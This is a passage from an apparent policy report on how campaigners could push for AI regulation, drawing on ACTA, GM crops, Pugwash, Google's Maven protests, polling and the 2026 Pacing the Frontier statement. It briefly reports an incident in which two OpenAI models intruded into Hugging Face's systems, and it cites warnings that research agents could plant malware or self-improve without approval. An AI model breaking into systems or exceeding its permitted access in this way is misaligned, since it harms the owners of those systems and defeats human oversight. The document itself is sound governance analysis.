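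The theory predicts when companies will lose their advantage, but is less informative about what replaces it. What replaced it was very different in two European campaigns.

### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) drew little attention outside digital rights groups for four years. The United States, the EU, Japan and several other governments negotiated it between 2008 and 2010 to strengthen enforcement against fake goods and online copying, and kept the early drafts secret. During those four years, digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights and La Quadrature du Net in France, published leaks and lobbied members of the European Parliament.

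That changed within days in January 2012. On 18 January, Wikipedia and thousands of other websites shut down or displayed banners to protest two American copyright bills, which Congress soon shelved. The next day, the Polish government confirmed that it would sign ACTA. Tens of thousands of people, many of them very young, marched in protest through Polish cities in freezing weather. The EU and 22 of its members signed on 26 January anyway, and the member of the European Parliament responsible for the agreement resigned in protest at how governments had handled it. On 3 February, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification. On 11 February, people protested in about 200 European cities.

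In July the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement never took effect, because only Japan ratified it.

Opinion moved unusually fast, but campaigners also needed only a single majority vote to defeat the agreement, because the Parliament had gained the power to veto trade agreements in 2009. Protesters believed that the agreement threatened something they used every day. The digital rights groups had spent years analysing the text, so they could explain it when journalists and legislators suddenly became interested. Some of what the protesters believed was out of date, since negotiators had already dropped the harshest proposals, such as cutting off the internet connections of people who repeatedly shared files.

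The victory over ACTA lasted, but protests against a later EU copyright law failed. In March 2019 well over 100,000 people marched against the law in Germany, and about five million signed a petition, but the European Parliament passed it by 348 votes to 274. This time musicians, authors and newspaper publishers campaigned loudly in favour, presenting the law as a way to make American technology giants pay artists. Public attention had reduced the advantage of quiet lobbying, but it could not determine the outcome when both sides had public support.

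### Genetically modified crops

European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops built up over about three years. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn the first shiploads of American GM soya reached Europe, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with GM crops, but the officials who had vouched for the beef were now vouching for the soya. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and consumer groups campaigned against the imports, and by early 1999 British newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein foods" nearly every day.

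The pressure affected shops before it affected governments. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its large competitors soon followed. In April 1999 Unilever, Nestlé and Cadbury did the same in Britain within about a week. Because GM soya was no cheaper or tastier for shoppers, supermarkets had little reason to risk losing customers over it, and a worried minority could change what everyone bought.

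The EU also approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. The effect then spread abroad through trade. American maize farmers lost most of their European sales, and in 2004 Monsanto shelved its GM wheat after foreign buyers said they would refuse it. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization in 2006, but shoppers still didn't want the products.

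The results have lasted much longer than the newspaper coverage. The EU requires labels on GM food, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of GM crops that the EU has approved. More than half have done so. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed animals. Meat from those animals needs no label, so shoppers don't see that GM feed was used, and the trade has continued much as before.

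It is doubtful that the campaign made anyone safer. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and found that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred crops. The campaign also had harmful effects. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, partly because it feared losing its own exports to Europe. Public attention gave campaigners power over an industry whether or not they were right.

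AI campaigners could look for buyers to play the role that supermarkets played with soya, such as banks, schools or hospitals that would rather avoid an argument over an untested model. This would be harder than it was with soya, because a hospital that gives up a good model loses something valuable, while a supermarket that changed its soya supplier lost very little. Models that a company uses only internally also resemble the feed trade, since customers never see them and can't refuse them.

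### What people think of AI

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February 2026, while 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly. A July poll by YouGov also found 63 per cent, with majorities among Democrats (68), independents (65) and Republicans (56). TechRadar reports 71 per cent from a poll for *The Economist*.

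Most Americans also say they would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. In one poll collected by Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for regulation, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Team Human, the creators' campaign for a slowdown, cites a September 2026 poll in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners quote the polls that suit them, and respondents who support a pause in a survey have not heard the drawbacks.

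Concern about AI varies widely between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy but 16 per cent in South Korea. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries published that year, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. In a British poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, 87 per cent supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

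China is the most important exception. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample came from people online, who tend to be richer and more urban than the rest of the country, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling alone. Of the two leading AI powers, campaigners can at present expect public pressure only in the United States.

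### How much weight voters give it

None of those international surveys measured how AI ranks against other issues. The best evidence on that comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) report two further results, shown beside the two from earlier in the year.

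| What voters were asked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent is federal action on AI regulation? (May) | 77% said extremely or very | Balara |
| Which one issue should candidates talk about? (July) | AI below 4% | Daniller and colleagues |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (October) | 3% said AI data centres | Reason |
| How much did AI data centres matter to your vote? (November) | A major factor or more for over half | CBS News |

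Most people say AI matters when a pollster mentions it, but almost all voters choose something else when they have to pick one issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the leading issues before the election were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Senior congressional staff, who help decide what politicians spend time on, had a similar view of voters' priorities. In the spring, only 6 per cent of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 per cent expected the cost of living to be (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

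AI has still risen in rank because it started from almost nothing. Three per cent of voters is a small share, but Reason notes that nobody would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024.

In July, 51 per cent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share among the twelve policies that Daniller and colleagues asked about. In Culpepper's theory, voters' attention hurts companies partly because parties compete to respond to it, but the parties had barely begun to compete on AI.

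### Jobs and incidents

Americans increasingly fear that AI will cut jobs, but far fewer fear losing their own. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Saad (2026) found that 27 per cent of US workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. People are more likely to organise against a loss they expect to suffer personally, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what they will do. That figure could rise quickly if layoffs spread.

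The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 seems to have had little direct effect on the public, although safety groups had long expected an event of this kind to get the public's attention. Most participants in Engagious' focus groups that summer had not heard of it. Nobody was injured, there were no pictures, and understanding why it mattered takes some knowledge of how companies test models. It probably did more to alarm ministers and company executives, who were already following the subject and who called for controls that September.

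An incident can trigger policy without drawing much public attention to the issue, by changing the minds of a few powerful people. This is quicker than persuading voters, but politicians can drop the issue when companies object if voters aren't paying attention.

### Data centres on the ballot

Local opposition to data centres has done more than anything else to make AI a political issue. On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and, in Maine, three six-month moratoriums. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industrial use, which would have allowed data centres there. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to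 review certain developments. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had also gone against data centres.

This record is striking, but it is weaker evidence about the whole country than the headline suggests. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and nine were non-binding. Votes also tend to happen where a project has already upset people.

Surveys show that opposition to data centres is wider than that. In August, University of Massachusetts researchers found that 65 per cent of Americans opposed one in their community, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned environmental concerns, such as the use of scarce water, and 15 per cent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and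 voters sent unmistakable message*, adds electricity costs and local control to these reasons.

The researchers argue that the backlash helped Democrats win, and Chow agrees. In exit polls, most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. This is consistent with the argument, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so the polls would look similar if the issue had changed nobody's vote. CBS News (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses mainly to the economy. Democrats who put data centres in their advertisements also did worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, leaving little to argue about. That may be right, which would mean the issue influenced what candidates promised more than who won.

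The effect of local bans on frontier AI is less clear. A company that can't build in one Ohio township can usually build in another, so each ban affects a tiny share of the world's computing power. If refusals spread, training would become slower and more expensive, and some of it would move abroad. Data centres have also met opposition outside the United States. In 2022 Meta dropped plans for a huge data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after opponents won the local election and national politicians turned against it.

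Most opponents of data centres also want things that have little to do with dangerous models. If a company paid for its own power plant, recycled its water and built further from houses, many of the objections would disappear, but the models it trained there would be no safer. The best hope for safety groups is probably an indirect benefit. Legislators who have seen voters punish the industry once may be less afraid to vote for compulsory testing, especially if someone has already written the bill.

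### Buying and borrowing an audience

Some campaigners have tried to draw public attention to AI directly. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with initial spending of six or seven figures in each state. Others work with online video creators, who already have the audience that safety groups lack. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video that it paid another creator to collaborate on received 1.6 million.

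Team Human is the largest attempt so far. It asks people to sign a short statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the signatures are due to go to lawmakers in Brussels and Washington. The creators involved include Mark Rober, with 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with almost 26 million. American signatories also give their postcode so that the campaign can send their names to their representative in Congress. This is sensible, because representatives care much more about their constituents than about people elsewhere, even when far more people elsewhere have signed.

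The total of 300 million subscribers exaggerates the campaign's reach. Many people follow several of these channels, many live in countries with no influence over frontier AI, and some are too young to vote. The creators also signed for different reasons. One wrote about the July incident, another about the environment and a third about misinformation. A broad appeal like this can collect names quickly, but some signatories might be satisfied if governments offered a law against deepfakes.

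There is no sign yet that these campaigns have made AI a higher priority for voters. They may be more like the digital rights groups before January 2012, whose years of work did not bring ACTA to wide public attention but gave people ways to act once it had that attention.

### Attention fades, and disasters can misdirect it

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem typically rises and falls. People discover the problem with alarm and believe that a determined effort will solve it. Then they learn what the solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the present arrangement. Their interest then declines and moves to another problem. News organisations speed this up because they need something new to report.

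A short burst of public attention was enough to defeat ACTA because opponents needed to win only one parliamentary vote. Rules for frontier AI need enforcement for years after attention fades. Downs noticed, however, that agencies and programmes created at the peak of public interest often survive its decline. Campaigners can therefore ask for measures that don't depend on continued attention, such as an inspectorate with its own budget or a legal deadline that takes effect unless legislators vote to change it.

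Disasters shorten the cycle and give officials very little time to think. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, had nearly reached their own market. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a stalled drug bill, which grew out of his investigation into high prices. Within months Congress unanimously passed a version that dropped his proposals on patents and prices, the bill's original purpose. The most important new rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It greatly improved medicine, but it would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

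Germany's decision on nuclear power turned out worse. Within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government shut the country's oldest reactors, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all German reactors by 2022. The German anti-nuclear movement, which had prepared for decades, got what it wanted. But Germany did not face the tsunami risk that led to the Fukushima accident, and it burned more coal to replace the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

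An AI disaster could misdirect governments in the same way. If criminals used a freely downloadable model to attack a hospital network, a government might ban such models and leave alone the most capable ones, which are inside the companies. Much would depend on which bills were already written, as in 1962, and both campaigners and companies can write bills in advance.

### A billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, and it is hard to predict how this will affect their politics. So far, finding AI useful has not stopped people worrying about it. According to Fox News, 48 per cent of American voters used AI at least monthly by late 2025, up six points in about half a year, and 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years. Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use it monthly, and they had one of the largest increases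 in worry. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, published by The Brighter Side of News, reports that a later survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found much the same.

People who use AI regularly can also see for themselves that it fails, for example when a chatbot invents a court case. They may depend on it and still want it regulated, much as most drivers depend on their cars and support rules on brakes, licences and crash tests.

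But drivers have also fought hard against fuel taxes and speed limits, and AI users could likewise resist a rule that leaves them worse off. The crowds who defeated ACTA were defending a technology they loved against government restrictions, whereas GM soya had no such supporters. AI companies would try to recruit their users to defend AI in the same way. In March 2024, TikTok prompted its American users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban the app. The calls overwhelmed many offices, but the committee in charge approved the bill 50–0 the same day. Members mostly took the calls as proof of the company's power over its users, and a company whose chatbot people consult about their health, work and marriages would have much more of that power.

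## Scientists and company employees as allies

Voters cannot object to a model that a company keeps to itself as they can to a data centre, because they cannot see it. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems and shut it out. Nolan reported that OpenAI realised only days later that the intruder was two of its own models, one of them a research system it had never released. Campaigners outside the company could not have discovered this themselves.

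Much of the government's role in AI is also secret. CBS News found, for example, that the White House testing framework was still unpublished. Campaigners therefore need insiders, such as company employees and scientific advisers, who know the facts and can speak to decision-makers. Insiders matter even more in closed political systems, where leaders can ignore voters and foreign charities but still need experts.

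### Scientists who met across the Cold War divide

The best-studied example is in Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the history of Cold War scientists that Price found convincing. In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences became regular, and smaller groups formed around them. Soviet participants needed official permission to attend and reported to the authorities afterwards. They could hardly criticise their government in public, but they were well placed to carry ideas home because some already advised ministers and party leaders on weapons. Those leaders could adopt a foreign idea without saying where it came from.

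In the early 1960s, for example, talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck because the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists together proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes". That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy he would accept some. The governments still disagreed about how many human inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

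Scientists got further in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet nuclear tests the year before, but the Reagan administration kept testing and argued that nobody could verify a ban. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This let private American citizens monitor one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union without a treaty.

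On missile defence, the Western scientists had to change Soviet officials' belief that a system for shooting down missiles was harmless because it was defensive. At Pugwash meetings from 1964, Americans argued that such a system would push the other side to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The Soviet premier still rejected this argument in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. When Ronald Reagan announced plans for a missile shield in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists under Velikhov concluded that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. They advised against building a Soviet copy, and Gorbachev largely followed that advice.

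### Economic decline and Gorbachev's own aims

The main rival explanation is economic. By the mid-1980s the Soviet economy had almost stopped growing, and the military took a much larger share of it than in the United States, so a Soviet leader had to look for military savings whatever his physicists told him. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that this economic burden explains most of the Soviet retreat from the Cold War.

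Economic decline does not explain the earlier cases well, because the Soviet economy was still growing at a reasonable rate in 1963 and 1972. But those cases have other possible explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few weeks before Khrushchev accepted the black boxes, and Soviet missile defences around Moscow worked poorly.

The scientists' influence is harder to separate from Gorbachev's own aims. Velikhov's committee had been making much the same case since 1983, and Gorbachev's predecessors did far less with it. The scientists therefore probably had more effect on which steps Gorbachev took, and on whether foreigners believed him, than on his wish to end the arms race. That is still a lot of influence, because a shortage of money gives a leader a reason to stop testing weapons but not to let American seismologists check that he has stopped.

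The closed Soviet system made this influence both necessary and possible. Evangelista found that as Soviet politics opened up in the late 1980s, generals and weapons makers could also lobby openly, and a few well-placed scientists could no longer settle a question by persuading one man.

### What employees won at Google

A technology company resembles a closed state in some ways, since a few executives make the decisions and outsiders see little. But it needs its employees more than most governments need any particular scientist. In March 2018, news came out that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

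*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes other successes from the same year. Fifty researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon clarified that it would not develop autonomous weapons. In November, 20,000 Google workers walked out over sexual harassment, which helped end a rule that kept full-time employees' complaints out of court. Protests at several companies against contracts with American immigration agencies had less clear results.

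Belfield attributes the successes to a shared culture and bargaining power, and considers both crucial. AI researchers went to the same conferences and had strong norms of responsibility, which helped them act together. They could also harm an employer that refused to agree, because AI specialists were scarce and hard to replace. Even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google also depended on consumers, who might care about bad publicity. The threat to leave was credible too. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. However, few employees belonged to unions, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

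Belfield belonged to the community he describes, and his account stops in 2019, near the high point of this activism. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, so the protest affected Google more than the Pentagon. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The employees did keep Google out of some military work, but only for a few years.

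Employees can also use their power against caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company staying intact.

The following June, a small group of current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection for people who speak out about risks. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI, lists the four commitments they wanted from companies:

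- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company
- a culture in which staff may take criticism to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

California's frontier AI law later protected employees who report serious dangers, though it does not give them everything on this list.

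### Whether staff still have bargaining power

AI now does much of the work that used to require these employees' scarce skills. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. Belfield had expected that employees might lose power if more people trained in AI or if the work needed less skill, but he did not consider that the AI their employers build might replace them.

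An ordinary engineer's threat to leave is probably weaker than it was in 2018, because models can do much of the work while the company finds a replacement. The most senior researchers, by contrast, decide what the models should work on, so each of them now directs far more work than before, and losing a dozen to a rival could badly hurt a company. If AI learns to choose research directions, their power will decline too. Employees who might want to refuse some kind of work therefore have a reason to organise soon.

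Money has also changed many employees' position. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so longer-serving staff may be rich enough to resign on principle. But they own shares themselves and could lose a lot of money if the company slowed down.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. It says society may need to buy time, but competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

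The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and many don't want a pause, as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks so many people could sign because of this distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees provided 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The total has since reached 1,386. A count that Mowshowitz quotes from that evening puts the share of staff who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These shares use staff numbers from LinkedIn, which include people in sales and administration, so they probably understate support among researchers. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously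 missing.

The statement's signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI had pointed to the same need.

This makes *Pacing the Frontier* very different from the Maven letter, in which Google employees asked their employer to give up a contract it wanted to keep. The 2026 signatories asked their government for something their employers also wanted, and some of them ran those employers. Civil society played a supporting role, since two nonprofits helped organise the statement, according to the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift.

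### What the companies announced in November

On 30 November, both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and to let the government block dangerous models, including those that companies use only internally.

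OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A single number would be easy to compare, but a model can become much better at hacking or planning without predicting text much better.

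The July statement may have helped Amodei and Pachocki, although it cannot have persuaded them, since both signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help everyone see that others also thought coordination might be necessary. An executive who knows that senior people at rival companies share a worry can propose a limit with less fear of looking weak.

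Several other things could have produced the November announcements without the statement:

- **The Hugging Face incident.** Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it made OpenAI pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- **Faster progress.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, gave as his first reason that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
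- **Pressure from governments.** Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay another, so both companies had reason to prefer predictable rules. The sponsors of three state AI laws had also asked for a pacing agreement, in the September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

The incident and the faster progress probably explain more than the statement does, because they alarmed executives and employees at the same time. There is no publicly known case of a company slowing down because its staff demanded it after its leaders had resisted, which would be clear evidence of employee influence.

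The effect of Anthropic's steps also looks small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long each step would delay AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Step | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
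|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. A waiting period also has a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are medians from a model with a lot of uncertainty, and Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. The two sets of estimates also share a model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But simple arithmetic also suggests that the total delay would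 be short. If dangerous AI is six generations of models away, as Häggström (2026) assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, six waits of 14 days add up to at most 84 days.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Lifland sees some value in practising a waiting period before a law requires one. A company that has tried it can tell legislators how to write the rule, and will find it harder to argue that the rule is impossible to follow.

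The July statement was addressed to the US government, which has not visibly taken up the request. The government's main initiative since then was the September order and industry accord that Robles reported. The signatories had asked for an international effort, but an accord with American companies can't control the pace of Chinese ones.

### What independent groups can do in China

A law that took effect in 2017 requires foreign charities in China to register with the police, find an official Chinese sponsor and keep out of politics. Chinese groups also need official approval, and the authorities have jailed labour organisers and feminists. Groups can do more where their work helps the central government control local officials or companies. Since 2015, for example, registered environmental groups have been able to sue polluters.

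The boomerang pattern fails at almost every step in China. A Chinese group that asked foreigners to put pressure on Beijing would risk being shut down, and Hall and colleagues describe Chinese activists who present joint complaints as individual ones to hide that they are organised. Few foreign governments have much that China needs. The United States has the most leverage, but it already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese leaders could easily treat an American campaign against Chinese AI as part of the same rivalry.

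The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, an environmental group in Beijing, found a way to use outside pressure safely. It collects the government's pollution records and shows foreign brands which of their suppliers are breaking the rules. Apple began working with the institute after it criticised Apple's supply chain in 2011. The pressure came from the brands and fell on factories, so it did not challenge the Communist Party. Something similar might work for AI if foreign companies asked Chinese developers for safety test results before buying from them. But many Chinese AI models are free to download, and people who download them have no contract to negotiate.

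China is an extreme case, but 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding, according to Hall and colleagues. India, a democracy, barred 14,500 NGOs from receiving money from abroad between 2014 and 2019. Foundations in a few rich countries fund much of the world's work on AI safety, so these laws stop groups in many other countries from accepting that money. Russian groups have responded by working as consulting firms, and Russian and Chinese climate groups press their governments at UN summits instead of at home.

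### Scientific dialogues with China

Contact between scientists is more promising, and has some history in China. A Chinese physicist attended the first Pugwash conference. From 1988, American and Chinese weapons scientists held regular private meetings on arms control, and China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. Some participants think the meetings helped by training Chinese experts who could explain arms control to their leaders. But China was also under diplomatic pressure, and signed only after finishing a final series of tests.

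The closest equivalent on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. They bring together leading Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and senior Chinese ones such as Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

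Chinese and Western researchers then worked on what this red line would require. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents doing research could plant malware in a developer's systems, and that automated research could speed up progress so much that governments fail to notice a new threat in time to respond. A ban on uncontrolled self-improvement has since become one of the most common demands in AI campaigning. Chinese academics have also discussed how a pause might work. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai sets out the case for a verified pause at leading laboratories in several countries at once, because a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind.

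The dialogues have therefore produced shared language and some joint research, but nobody has shown that they changed Chinese policy. In September 2025 an official Chinese framework on AI safety listed loss of human control among the risks, but Chinese experts could have reached that view from their own research. Evangelista could use memoirs and archives that became available as the Soviet Union opened up and collapsed. Similar evidence about Chinese decisions on AI may not appear for decades, if ever, so the dialogues could be more influential than anyone can now show.

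AI scientists also face problems that Pugwash did not. Many of the best work for competing companies or own shares in them, whereas the physicists who discussed test bans were not selling nuclear weapons. American scientists who work with Chinese colleagues may also come under suspicion at home. But each country would need to know that the other was not secretly training a more powerful model, and scientists from both could work together to develop and test ways to check this before their governments were ready to negotiate, much as the black boxes addressed the problem of detecting nuclear tests. Price notes that Evangelista's evidence favours this kind of engagement over isolation and boycotts, though researchers have not compared the two approaches systematically.

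### Softened demands and company interests

The July statement shows how working with insiders can soften a demand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, objected to the statement's opening claim that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is too mild, but thinks a stronger text would have lost many of the signatures that made people pay attention.

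The other objection concerns the companies' own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think AI companies should decide how fast to go. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A common speed limit could protect the leading company's position, whatever its motives. Amodei also rejects the complete stop or pause in AI development that the moratorium's supporters want.

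Evangelista looked for scientists who told leaders what they did not want to hear. By that standard, the July statement is weak evidence that employees can influence AI companies, because two of the companies welcomed it. It is better evidence about the risk. People who profit from fast progress have a reason to play down its dangers, so their warnings are more credible than their praise. The groups that demanded a moratorium in September quoted developers' warnings but did not accept the developers' remedy.

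Insiders and outsiders can also help each other without agreeing, because a radical demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. In AI governance, this would require protesters who keep asking for more than the companies offer, and experts whose proposals go further than the companies would choose. Employees can't easily be those experts while they hold shares and depend on their managers for promotion. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could learn much of what employees know without holding shares, as long as someone other than the company pays them.

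## Monitoring and lawsuits after rules or promises exist

Most international promises don't assign anyone to check that they are kept, so campaigners often do it themselves. They collect evidence of what a government or company is doing, compare it with what it promised and publicize any gap. They then try to make the government or company face consequences by taking the evidence to donors, customers, voters or a court.

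### Landmine Monitor

The landmine treaty relies mainly on its members to report honestly to the UN each year on their stocks and minefields, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up its own monitoring project, Landmine Monitor, in 1998. The treaty also has a procedure for sending a fact-finding mission, but no member used it in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Landmine Monitor now provides research for both the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, according to ICBL-CMC, so the people who record violations work for organisations that want to end those violations.

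The researchers track who uses, makes, stockpiles and transfers mines, how much land members have cleared, who is hurt by mines and who pays for the work. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) shows separate specialists covering ban policy, clearance, casualties and funding. The researchers compare governments' reports with evidence from hospitals, journalists, deminers and local researchers.

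Even counting victims is difficult. In its preliminary figures for 2025, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) recorded 745 casualties in Myanmar. Five months later the total was 1,891, as ABC News reported. The true number may be higher, because many casualties go unreported, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. Casualties can also rise without anyone laying more mines. Syria's rose by more than half in 2025 because people were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government.

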